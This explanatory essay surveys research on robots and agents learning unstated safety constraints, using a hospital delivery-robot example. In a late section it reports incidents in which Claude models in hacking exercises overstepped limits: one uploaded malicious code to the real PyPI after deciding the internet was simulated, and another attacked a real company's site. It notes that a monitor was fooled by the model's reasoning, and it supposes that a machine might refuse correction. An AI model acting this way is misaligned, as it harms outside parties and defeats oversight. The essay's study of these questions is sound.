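Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Most new things in a hospital are neither that valuable nor that dangerous. A robot that stopped for every new poster, trolley or floor polish would make few deliveries, and the staff would probably switch its caution off.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that, under their assumptions, no method can pick out the harmless novelties from the same demonstrations and still guarantee safety. They describe each demonstrated way of working by its average features, such as minutes spent near the beds. They assume that every demonstration is safe and every constraint is a limit on a weighted sum of these features.

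Suppose one porter spends 10 minutes per shift in the corridor and 2 near the beds, and another spends 2 in the corridor and 8 near the beds. A robot that behaves like each of them half the time averages 6 minutes in the corridor and 5 near the beds. Any weighted sum of the robot's two times is halfway between the same sums for the two porters. If both porters stay within a limit on that sum, the robot does too, even if nobody knows what the limit is. The robot may therefore adopt any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours without knowing the porters' goals.

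If "minutes in the corridor with the light on" is one of the features, its value is zero in every recording and therefore in every mixture. The robot correctly stays out of the lit corridor, but it also never takes the lift if no porter did. Lindner and colleagues show that for any behaviour outside the set of mixtures, some combination of goals and constraints would explain every demonstration perfectly but forbid that behaviour. The set of mixtures is therefore the largest set that demonstrations alone can guarantee to be safe. For the robot to use the lift, it needs another source of information, or its owners have to accept some risk.

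The guarantee still depends on which features the robot records. If it recorded "minutes in the corridor" and "minutes with the light on" separately, a mixture could include some of both, and the guarantee would not cover the isolation rule, which concerns the two together. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes the mixture approach as unsuitable for its test environments and instead uses a decision tree, which keeps only the most informative features and produces constraints that people can read.

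In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from demonstrations of cars turning left and right at a junction, then applied them to a car going straight on. The car drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. With fewer, the program often found no acceptable way to cross, so the car stood still before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. Methods that inferred only a reward made more progress but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely.

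### Accepting a measured risk

In earlier work, Chou, Ozay and Berenson planned routes that satisfied every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), they say that this is impossible in most realistic settings, such as a robot arm in a cluttered home, because too many possible constraints remain.

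The method still works out the full set of consistent constraints, using the KKT conditions, but assigns probabilities to them. The robot then looks for either an efficient plan that meets a chosen probability of being safe or the safest plan it can find. If it assigns a 10% probability to a rule against using the lit corridor, it will take the detour when its owners demand 95% safety and may use the corridor when they accept 80%. As it moves, it updates its beliefs based on what its sensors detect.

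In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had a thrust limit that training had not tested. It carried a load of unknown weight past obstacles of unknown size. In its single demonstration, the squared thrust never exceeded 97.85, and it followed from the KKT conditions that no thrust limit had affected the flight. Values up to 97.85 were therefore known to be safe, but values between 97.85 and 100 remained uncertain. The quadrotor's first plan entered that range to clear every possible obstacle, with backup plans in case it hit the limit.

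With the paper's method, the quadrotor broke an average of 0.54 constraints per task. A planner that sampled possible constraints and satisfied as many as it could broke 1.30, and one that treated everything as safe unless the demonstrations proved otherwise broke 9.10. In a separate maze, where the quadrotor could detect obstacles two metres away, the paper's method never collided and had an average cost of 1.28. Requiring guaranteed safety raised the earlier planner's cost to 6.29, almost five times as high.

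This approach works well when a robot can discover a violation without much harm, by bumping into a shelf or straining a motor. But the robot has no sensor for infection. It could break the isolation rule every day without its beliefs changing, so somebody has to supply the missing information.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines caution with questions. The robot collects the real environments it encounters into batches, asks a person which of several reward functions would work best in each, and updates its beliefs about the weights. Until the answers arrive, it plans cautiously. The hospital robot would take the detour on the first evening when the light was on, and the porter's later answer would decide whether it kept doing so. If the new thing were a lift, the answer would let the robot use it, so caution would hold the robot back only until someone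 replied.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that combines caution and asking in one calculation. Its *mentor*, a person or policy known to be safe, can choose an action whenever the agent defers. The agent considers a large set of *world-models* that each predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get, given everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates with experience.

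At each step, the agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a fraction β. (This β has nothing to do with Alice's skill.) It then finds the policy with the highest reward in the worst of the models it kept. Suppose the hospital robot has three models left:

- Model A (90%): the lit corridor and the lift are both fine.
- Model B (6%): reward falls to zero for ever once the robot enters the corridor while the light is on.
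- Model C (4%): reward falls to zero for ever once the robot uses the lift.

| Pessimism β | Models kept | Lit corridor | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | A | allowed | allowed |
| 0.95 | A and B | avoided | allowed |
| 0.97 | A, B and C | avoided | avoided |

The likelihood ratio of 1 that kept the robot from learning the rule helps here, because no amount of uneventful experience can make the robot rule out model B. But such experience can't make it rule out model C either, and C's rule is false. Only the prior ranks B above C, so choosing a β that separates the real rule from the false one takes luck.

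To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, weighted by probability. It calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount. It also defers whenever its worst-case reward is zero, which means every available plan could be disastrous.

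Suppose β is 0.97 and the lift would save a lot of time. The robot will sometimes draw model A and a mentor who uses the lift. It then sees a large possible gain and calls the porter. If the porter takes the lift and nothing bad happens, that refutes model C, and the robot can use the lift from then on. When the light is on, the porter takes the detour. The robot learns that the porter does this, sees little to gain from asking again and takes the detour by itself.

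### What the theorems promise

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results:

1. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor.
2. The probability that it defers falls to zero.
3. If an event E has never happened, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Unless the mentor's action causes E, the probability that it never happens is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

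In the last formula, w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c compares w with the prior probability of a second model, which is identical except that reward drops to zero forever once E happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this second model in its set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

Nobody has to describe E or even know that it is bad, but the agent does need a suitable set of models. Cohen and Hutter assume that the set contains every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory, including the true one. They also assume that a program within similar limits can recognise E from the agent's history. Entering a lit corridor is easy to recognise if the history includes the lamp, but the theorem offers no protection if the robot's sensors do not register the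 lamp.

The guarantee also covers only the first time an event happens. If the porter rushes blood through the lit corridor once, "entering the lit corridor" is no longer unprecedented. "Entering it without an emergency" is still unprecedented, but it requires more pessimism because it is a more complicated event.

The pessimism required can be extreme. If the true model has a prior probability of 1% and c is one in a thousand, β must be at least 0.9999999 to limit the chance of causing E to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model becomes much more probable. Even if its probability reached nearly 100%, β would still have to be about 0.99999, because c does not change until E happens.

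When the agent is pessimistic enough to be safe, it keeps a huge number of models, and for almost any action some of them predict disaster. In a post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen writes, "It is not clear to me how useful the agent would be" at that level of pessimism. Shah adds that such an agent may end up always deferring. This is consistent with the theorem that deferral falls to zero, because the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. A very pessimistic robot could call the porter on every trip for a century and still satisfy the theorem.

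There is some reason to expect more from a moderately pessimistic agent. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a coin at each step, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is set. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit many patterns that people overlook despite strong evidence. But nobody can run the agent in a complex world, because it has to update the probabilities of too many models. Cohen suggests approximating it with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past experience but predicts that the current plan will go badly. For the hospital robot, "a lit lamp means keep out" would be an obvious candidate.

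### Simpler pessimists

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to imitation. Developers often train an agent to earn reward while staying close to a model of how a person behaves. If the model is unsure what the person would do, the agent can exploit that uncertainty. The paper recommends a pessimistic model that may refuse to choose any action. Its principle is "Don't do anything I might never do". The porter might never enter a lit corridor, so the robot should not enter one either, even without proof that the porter never would.

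*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) changes the rewards instead of searching for the worst model. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. An agent used to high rewards therefore has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. If the value of its best plan falls to −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

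The larger L is, the smaller the danger needed to make the agent defer to the mentor. Suppose the best plan normally earns 0.9 per step but has a probability q of leading at once to a permanent reward of −L. Its value is 0.9(1 − q) − Lq, which reaches −1 when q is 1.9/(L + 0.9). If L is 100, the agent defers at a danger of about 1.9%, and if L is 1,000, it defers at about 0.19%. If a familiar detour is available, the agent takes it without needing the mentor.

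Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of this at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Unlike the 2020 agent, this one comes with a bound on how fast it learns. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any small positive ε. But the main terms of the underlying bound grow with the square of L, so doubling L roughly quadruples them, and a more cautious agent may need to learn from its mentors for much longer.

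Ebtekar and Cohen also have a partial answer to the objection that every situation is new in some way. They measure how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest program that could read the agent's history and stop at exactly that moment. A short program can pick out "the first time the lamp is lit", but picking out one ordinary Tuesday delivery usually takes a longer one. The agent is most cautious at moments that a short program can pick out. This removes a lot of trivial novelty but not all of it, since the program for "the first time the robot sees a Christmas tree" is also short.

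These proofs assume an ideal reasoner, but a real robot would use a trained network to predict the consequences of its actions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, an October 2026 paper, calculates how much prediction error an agent can tolerate before the error changes its decisions to defer. It also gives a counterexample showing that preserving those decisions does not guarantee that the agent avoids the same events. Nobody has checked whether trained agents meet the paper's assumptions.

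### Caution in language-model agents

Language-model agents do not usually keep an explicit list of possible worlds, so developers have to train caution into them. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning instead makes them less cautious. The agents received office requests that seemed harmless but were occasionally dangerous because of a hidden fact. An agent could discover that fact by checking first, but each check slightly reduced its reward. Since acting at once usually worked, training for the highest average reward taught the agents to stop checking.

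Their alternative gives more weight to the worst outcomes. For each request, it runs the agent several times, rescales the rewards to a common spread and weights each run by e^(−2 × reward). If one run in ten ends in disaster and the other nine do equally well, the disaster gets about 99% of the weight instead of 10%. The table shows how often two of the three models they tested caused harm when the hidden danger was present.

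| Model and test | Before training | Trained on average reward | Trained with TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

Multiplying the penalties by 4 or 8 did not fix ordinary training, because that training rescales the rewards within each group of runs, which cancels most of the increase. TAP made both agents safer on both tests, and they still completed most of the harmless tasks. However, three of the four harm rates under TAP remain far too high for a hard constraint.

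TAP can only give extra weight to disasters that occur during training. On SafeTask, the danger was present in about 12% of episodes, and on CAPE-Bench the researchers raised its frequency in training to 40%. If the lamp never comes on in training, no run ends badly because of it, so TAP has nothing to weight. An agent might learn a general habit of checking first and apply it to a lit lamp, but these tests used the same kinds of hidden danger as training.

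## When does a machine fail to notice that a new constraint applies?

A cautious robot takes the detour or calls the porter only if it detects that the lit corridor differs from the one in its recordings. It may miss the difference because it has no feature for the lamp, or because it registers the lamp but still scores the corridor as familiar, since everything else is the same. It may also have settled on a wrong rule that fits the porter's trips better than any other rule it can consider. Language models can also detect clear evidence of something new and explain it away.

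### A trigger the machine never learned to represent

Lidar cannot detect a lamp's colour, but even a robot with a good camera can miss the lamp, because training does little to make a neural network keep information that never affects its reward. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent jumped over it and kept heading right. The researchers let the agent ask an expert program for its next move and compared several signals for deciding when it should ask.

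When the agent asked for help based on uncertainty about its next move, it did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Anomaly detectors that examined the screen, or the agent's internal representation of it, did better than the uncertainty signals, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs to decide when to ask, using the test levels, which a developer could not normally do. The program that saw the raw screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second program had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. This suggests that the agent's representation leaves out the coin, in which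 case no detector built on that representation can react to a misplaced coin. Training is similarly unlikely to make the delivery robot represent a lamp that is dark in every recording.

A person watching a machine can notice constraints that it misses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use human feedback to map an agent's blind spots. In their tests, a program that knew the right actions stood in for the person. It either let the agent act and interrupted bad actions, or demonstrated the task while the agent recorded every state where the agent would have acted differently.

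Both kinds of feedback produce misleading labels. A robot that cannot detect the light gets mixed labels for what looks to it like the same corridor. One "unacceptable" label is enough to prove a blind spot, but "acceptable" labels can't rule one out, however many there are. Demonstrations add another source of error, because a porter who turns left where the robot would have turned right may just have chosen an equally good route.

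The method cleans up the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which is common in crowdsourcing. The algorithm estimates how often each kind of label is wrong and how common blind spots are, uses those estimates to relabel the states, and repeats. A classifier then extends the result to unvisited states, and the agent asks for help wherever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

One test used a version of the game FlappyBird in which the bird should fly low near copper pipes but cannot tell copper from steel. The table shows the results when the supervisor objected only to serious mistakes.

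| When the agent asks for help | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| At blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| The same, after the supervisor reviewed each disagreement | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

The agent did worse when its disagreements with the demonstrator were reviewed than when it never asked. The demonstrator flew low from the start, so the disagreements arose early, when flying a little higher was still harmless. Those states were marked safe in the review, and the agent then flew on into danger that no demonstration had come near. Corrections worked better because they were given where the agent itself made mistakes.

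In the hospital, a supervisor would have to be watching on an evening when the light was on. The method also assumes that blind spots coincide with something the machine can detect. For instance, the robot's lidar might pick up a trolley of protective gowns that staff park outside the isolation rooms. If nothing the robot could detect changed with the light, the map could only mark the corridor as risky on every trip, and the robot would call the porter every day.

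An observer can also infer blind spots from an agent's behaviour. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) does this for a simulated agent that cannot tell red from green, and can also estimate what the agent assumes instead, such as that everything is green. An observer of the delivery robot might similarly work out that it treats every lamp as dark. But when 30% of the simulated agent's actions were noise, a version of the paper's model that did not account for noise inferred blind spots that did not exist.

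### One small light in a familiar corridor

Even if the robot registers the lamp, it still needs a measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and its measure may not match a person's. The robot in *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) turns each observation into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists from training using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The robot acts on its own if the score is above a threshold and asks an expert otherwise.

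The robot in the earlier example has 50 sensor readings of about 1 each, plus one reading for the lamp. Switching on the lamp lowers the similarity from 1 to √(50/51), or 0.990. A parked trolley that doubled just two of the other readings would lower it to 0.983. Any threshold strict enough to flag the lamp would also flag the trolley, and the robot would ask for help with both.

Many detectors apply such a test to the internal features of a trained network. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this cannot reliably detect whether an input is new. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distance in its features could separate pictures of dogs from the familiar classes. The distance test scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had only needed to tell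 cats from vehicles, so it had never learned what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Larger networks have the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which is more help than a detector would get in use. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder image sets. When the features do contain the difference, irrelevant features can obscure it. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised one detector's scores by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of novelty made other kinds harder to detect. The engineers would need pictures of a lit lamp to choose the directions that reveal one, and if they had thought to collect those pictures, they could have told the robot about the lamp directly.

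A network's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier can confidently label an object absent from its training data, yet be uncertain about an ambiguous picture of a familiar one. The paper finds that neither combining several networks nor training on sample outliers removes this mismatch.

Detectors can still catch large departures from training. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose language model sometimes proposes impossible steps, such as picking up the table. The networks that estimate the value of each step had never seen such steps and rated some of them highly. When the researchers trained several copies of these networks, their estimates varied about ten times as much on the impossible steps as on familiar ones, so a threshold could separate the two. But the researchers set that threshold using examples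 of unfamiliar steps, and picking up a table is much further from training than a lit lamp is.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) detects likely failures without training on examples of failure. One network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed, random network on familiar observations, so a large error signals an unfamiliar one. The method looks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, because robots often cope with brief novelty, and combines this with the robot's uncertainty about what to do next. This approach suits a robot that is about to drop a cup, but the delivery robot would drive smoothly through the lit corridor, with no uncertainty about its next action. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses labels that mark where a robot performed poorly and should have asked for help to learn when a robot should ask. A labeller who overlooked the lamp would see nothing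 wrong with the delivery robot's trip.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers tested 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, using 19 simulated environments and more than 2,600 trained policies. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of what was possible. To choose a policy before the test, the researchers tried candidates with a deliberately weakened agent. To decide how much to weaken it, they had to know how badly the real agent would do under the new conditions. They consider this a minimal assumption, but the hospital would have no such figure for a light that had never come on.

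### How more data can make a robot surer of a wrong rule

Suppose the light *was* on for 40 of the 100 recorded trips from the laboratory to the wards, and the porter took the detour on exactly those 40. The robot has no feature for the light and can consider only two rules, that the corridor closes at six in the evening and that it is closed to trolleys. Both are wrong, but each matches many of the trips by coincidence.

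| Rule | Detours it predicts (of 40) | Corridor trips it predicts (of 60) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed after six | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Closed to trolleys | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The robot assumes that the porter acts as the true rule predicts on 90% of trips and makes a mistake on the other 10%. Each correct prediction therefore multiplies a rule's likelihood by 0.9, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.1:

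- Closed after six: 0.9^70 × 0.1^30
- Closed to trolleys: 0.9^60 × 0.1^40

The ratio between them is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the robot started at 50% for each rule, it is now practically certain that the corridor closes at six. With ten trips in the same proportions it would have been 90% sure, and with 30 trips 99.9% sure, so each new batch of data makes it more confident in a false rule. When the light comes on at ten one morning, the robot is so confident in that rule that it drives in without calling the porter.

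This happens because the robot's probabilities must add up to 1 across the two rules it can consider, so evidence against one rule counts in favour of the other. Yet the robot had evidence that something was wrong, because the six o'clock rule failed on 30 of the 100 trips when it should have failed on about 10. If the rule were true, the porter would depart from it that often in only about one in 40 million sets of 100 trips. The calculation doesn't use this fact because it only compares the two rules with each other.

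In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) model human choice with the same number β that Scobee and Sastry use to describe how closely a person keeps to the lowest-cost option. The robot estimates β along with the hypothesis instead of fixing β in advance. If the person's behaviour looks erratic under every hypothesis, the right one is probably missing, and the robot can stop and ask.

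In the hospital example, suppose that the route a rule predicts has a cost one unit lower than the alternative. A porter who follows the rule 90% of the time then has a β of ln 9, or 2.2. The six o'clock rule is right only 70% of the time, which gives a β of 0.85. With each rule at its best-fitting β, the evidence still favors the six o'clock rule over the trolley rule by about 500 to 1, but the robot can tell from the low β that even its best rule explains the porter badly.

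Bobu and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm had features for three things a person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right answer with high confidence. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, it had low confidence in every hypothesis.

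The method failed when the person started from a different position. Some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, and from those demonstrations the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The hospital robot would make the same mistake if the light had come on every time after six and never earlier, because the six o'clock rule would fit all 100 trips and β would be high.

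The method also works with corrections, when a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have caused the same change in the features it knows about. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else, and the robot mostly ignores the push. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it does not teach the robot what the person wanted. In a study with 12 participants, the method reduced errors when people were correcting something outside the robot's hypotheses and made no measurable difference otherwise. The participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task.

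Bobu and colleagues add that a robot with a richer set of hypotheses can explain almost any single input, so it needs more input to discover that all its hypotheses are wrong. More input does not help with an untested constraint. If the light stays off, the hypothesis that the porter takes the quickest route fits every trip.

### When two features stop agreeing

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that machines should watch for features that always agreed in training but later stop agreeing. The main example in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Daniel Filan, is a set of pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". A system that earns reward for happy pictures could be responding to the face or to the word. The difference matters if the system later becomes able to change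 the words. *Concept extrapolation* means noticing that the features no longer agree, listing what the original goal might have meant, and extending the goal sensibly to the new situation.

Armstrong points out that unlabelled data can show which features can occur separately. If the hospital left a camera running for a year, the pictures would show the lamp lit on some days, even if nobody had labelled those days or made a delivery on them. The robot could then list two candidate rules, "use the corridor" and "use the corridor while the lamp is dark". A conservative robot would enter only when both rules allowed it, much as the Lavaland robot headed for a target that both sets of sensors recognised.

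Filan objects that something is always new. The Bitcoin blockchain, for example, is longer than ever before almost every day, and any concept could in principle change its meaning at the next block. Armstrong agrees that features split all the time but replies that very few of the splits matter to people. Filan then asks about candidate interpretations of what a person wants that contradict each other. In one, the person might always want a high bank balance, while in another they want a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Past that point no plan satisfies both, and averaging them gives indifference to the balance.

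Armstrong concedes that a conservative combination fails when values are strictly opposed, and describes it as a placeholder for a fuller method. That method would discount sudden reversals that nothing in a person's behaviour or stated preferences points to, just as scientists do not expect a law of nature to flip tomorrow for no reason.

This answer deals with the blockchain but causes trouble for untested constraints, because the isolation rule is also a reversal with no sign of it in the recorded trips. Only knowledge about hospitals makes the lamp a better reason for a reversal than the blockchain, and the robot has to get that knowledge from people or text. Armstrong also considers getting the right candidate onto the list harder than choosing it from the list. Getting it onto the list was the problem with the two false rules about the corridor.

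### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing malicious code to PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Before the upload, the model wrote that a security check on the site looked like the real internet, and that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay. It then concluded that the internet was simulated.

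The evidence was fairly clear. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. An internal research model spent much longer testing whether its surroundings were real, but it also interpreted the evidence differently during its task. It counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time counted 66%.

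Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge possible harm as the run went on. When the researchers paused the run shortly after the model had committed to the upload and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%. Reminders also lost their effect quickly. A message restating which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A plain statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped the original upload, though in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

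Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when its target was a fictional company and it came across a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed this rate (67%), while a banner forbidding access reduced it to 23% and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. In a normal exercise, the company with the right name is also the one the model may attack. In this case, as in Armstrong's examples, two features that usually occur together did not, and the model relied on the name.

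These cases only partly fit the problem of untested constraints. The porter's robot had never learned its rule, whereas Mythos 5 stated the relevant rule in its reasoning and then misjudged whether it applied. The cases are similar in how training may have contributed. Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A simulation contains no real outsiders to harm, so training seldom gave the models a reason to act on signs that a system was real. This explanation is plausible but not established, since Anthropic found no single root cause, and Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts as simulated in only about 0.025% of its training episodes.

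More varied training seems to help. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued with more exercises that reward a model for accepting a real obstacle. This version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

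A second model that checks the first one's work can make the same mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

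## In theory, must a human supervise for ever?

If the porter has to approve every move before the robot makes it, the robot doesn't need to have learned the isolation rule, because the porter will say no the first time the light comes on. But this protection lasts only as long as the porter keeps checking, and the hospital will want to know when the checking can stop. Under strong assumptions, a machine can ask a mentor for help on a shrinking share of its decisions and stay almost as safe as the mentor. The total number of questions keeps growing, though, and a machine that calculates it has learned enough may have a reason to refuse correction.

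### How many rules are still to come?

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 rules like the isolation rule, and each is active in one decision out of 10,000. (These numbers are illustrative and come from no study.) The chance that a particular rule stays untested through 10,000 decisions is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

About 368 of the 1,000 rules therefore remain untested at that point. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being active in the next decision, so that decision has about a 3.7% chance of activating an untested rule.

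The porter doesn't know how many rules exist, but can estimate this chance from a log. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, divides the number of rules seen exactly once by the number of decisions. Here about 368 rules will have come up exactly once, so the estimate is 368/10,000, or 3.7% again. After 100,000 decisions almost no rule remains untested, so the porter could stop checking with little risk.

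That result depends on all the rules being equally common. In a real hospital, some rules probably matter every day and others once in ten years. Suppose instead that there are infinitely many rules, and that the k-th most common applies in a fraction 0.1/k² of decisions, which is 10% for the first rule, 0.1% for the tenth and one in 100,000 for the hundredth. After T decisions, the chance that the next one involves a rule that hasn't applied before is about 0.28/√T.

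| Decisions so far | Chance of a new rule, 1,000 equally common rules | Chance of a new rule, long tail of rare rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 0.28% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.03% |

The hospital with the long tail looks safer at first, but new rules keep coming up. About 560 different rules come up in the first million decisions, and about 230 more in the second million.

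A person can tell from a log which kind of hospital this is. After 100,000 decisions, the log should contain about 89 rules seen exactly once if there is a long tail, and probably none or one if the rules are equally common. But a person has to keep the log, because the robot can't count rules it doesn't know. The estimate also holds only if next year's deliveries resemble last year's, and it gives a rule about squeaky wheels the same weight as a rule about infection.

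### Why asking less often can fail

In the hospital with the long tail, a robot that recognised the trigger of every new rule would have to call the porter only about 560 times in a million decisions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what happens when the robot has to work out for itself when to call.

On each of T steps, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and each action has some probability of avoiding one on that step. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all T steps, and its *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

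Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to fall to zero as T grows. This is stricter than the usual aim in learning theory, which requires only the average loss per step to fall to zero. A robot could meet the usual aim and still infect one ward after another, as long as the infections became rarer.

They also assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's advice about one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

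|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action in that situation, and L is a constant. If a robot in the lit corridor follows the porter's advice about the unlit one, the added risk of catastrophe is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, the paper proves that any algorithm whose share of questions falls to zero has a worst-case regret that rises to 1. The mentor is perfectly safe and the machine is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof builds a world in which this happens:

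1. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. Divide this range into f equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss has settled which.
2. The other action carries a small risk, at most L/(2f) in the middle of a section and zero at its edges. This satisfies local generalisation, yet an answer about one section reveals nothing about the next.
3. Choose f to be much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than T. The agent then never asks about most sections, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time.
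4. A wrong guess carries an average risk of L/(4f), and the agent makes about T/2 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about e^(−LT/(8f)), which shrinks to zero because T grows faster than f.

For example, let L be 1 and suppose the agent asks T^(2/3) questions over T steps. Over a million steps it asks 10,000 questions, and in a world with 100,000 sections the chance of catastrophe is about 68%. Over a billion steps it asks a million questions, but in a world with about 32 million sections the chance of catastrophe rises to 98%.

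The worst world depends on how long the agent runs, T, and its sections are finer when T is larger. In a hospital with a fixed number of sections, the robot could ask once in each and then work alone. The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee safety in every possible world while asking on an ever smaller share of steps, but it doesn't show that a real robot must fail.

A second impossibility result in the same paper is closer to the isolation rule. The mentor does the same thing everywhere except in one small section, and a single mistake is certain to be catastrophic, which breaks local generalisation. With 10,000 questions and 100,000 sections, the agent has at most a 10% chance of asking in the special section, although that section comes up about ten times in a million steps. If it never asks there, it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake. The mentor's policy is very simple,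 but every section looks equally new to the agent, so it can't tell where to ask.

### When asking less often is safe

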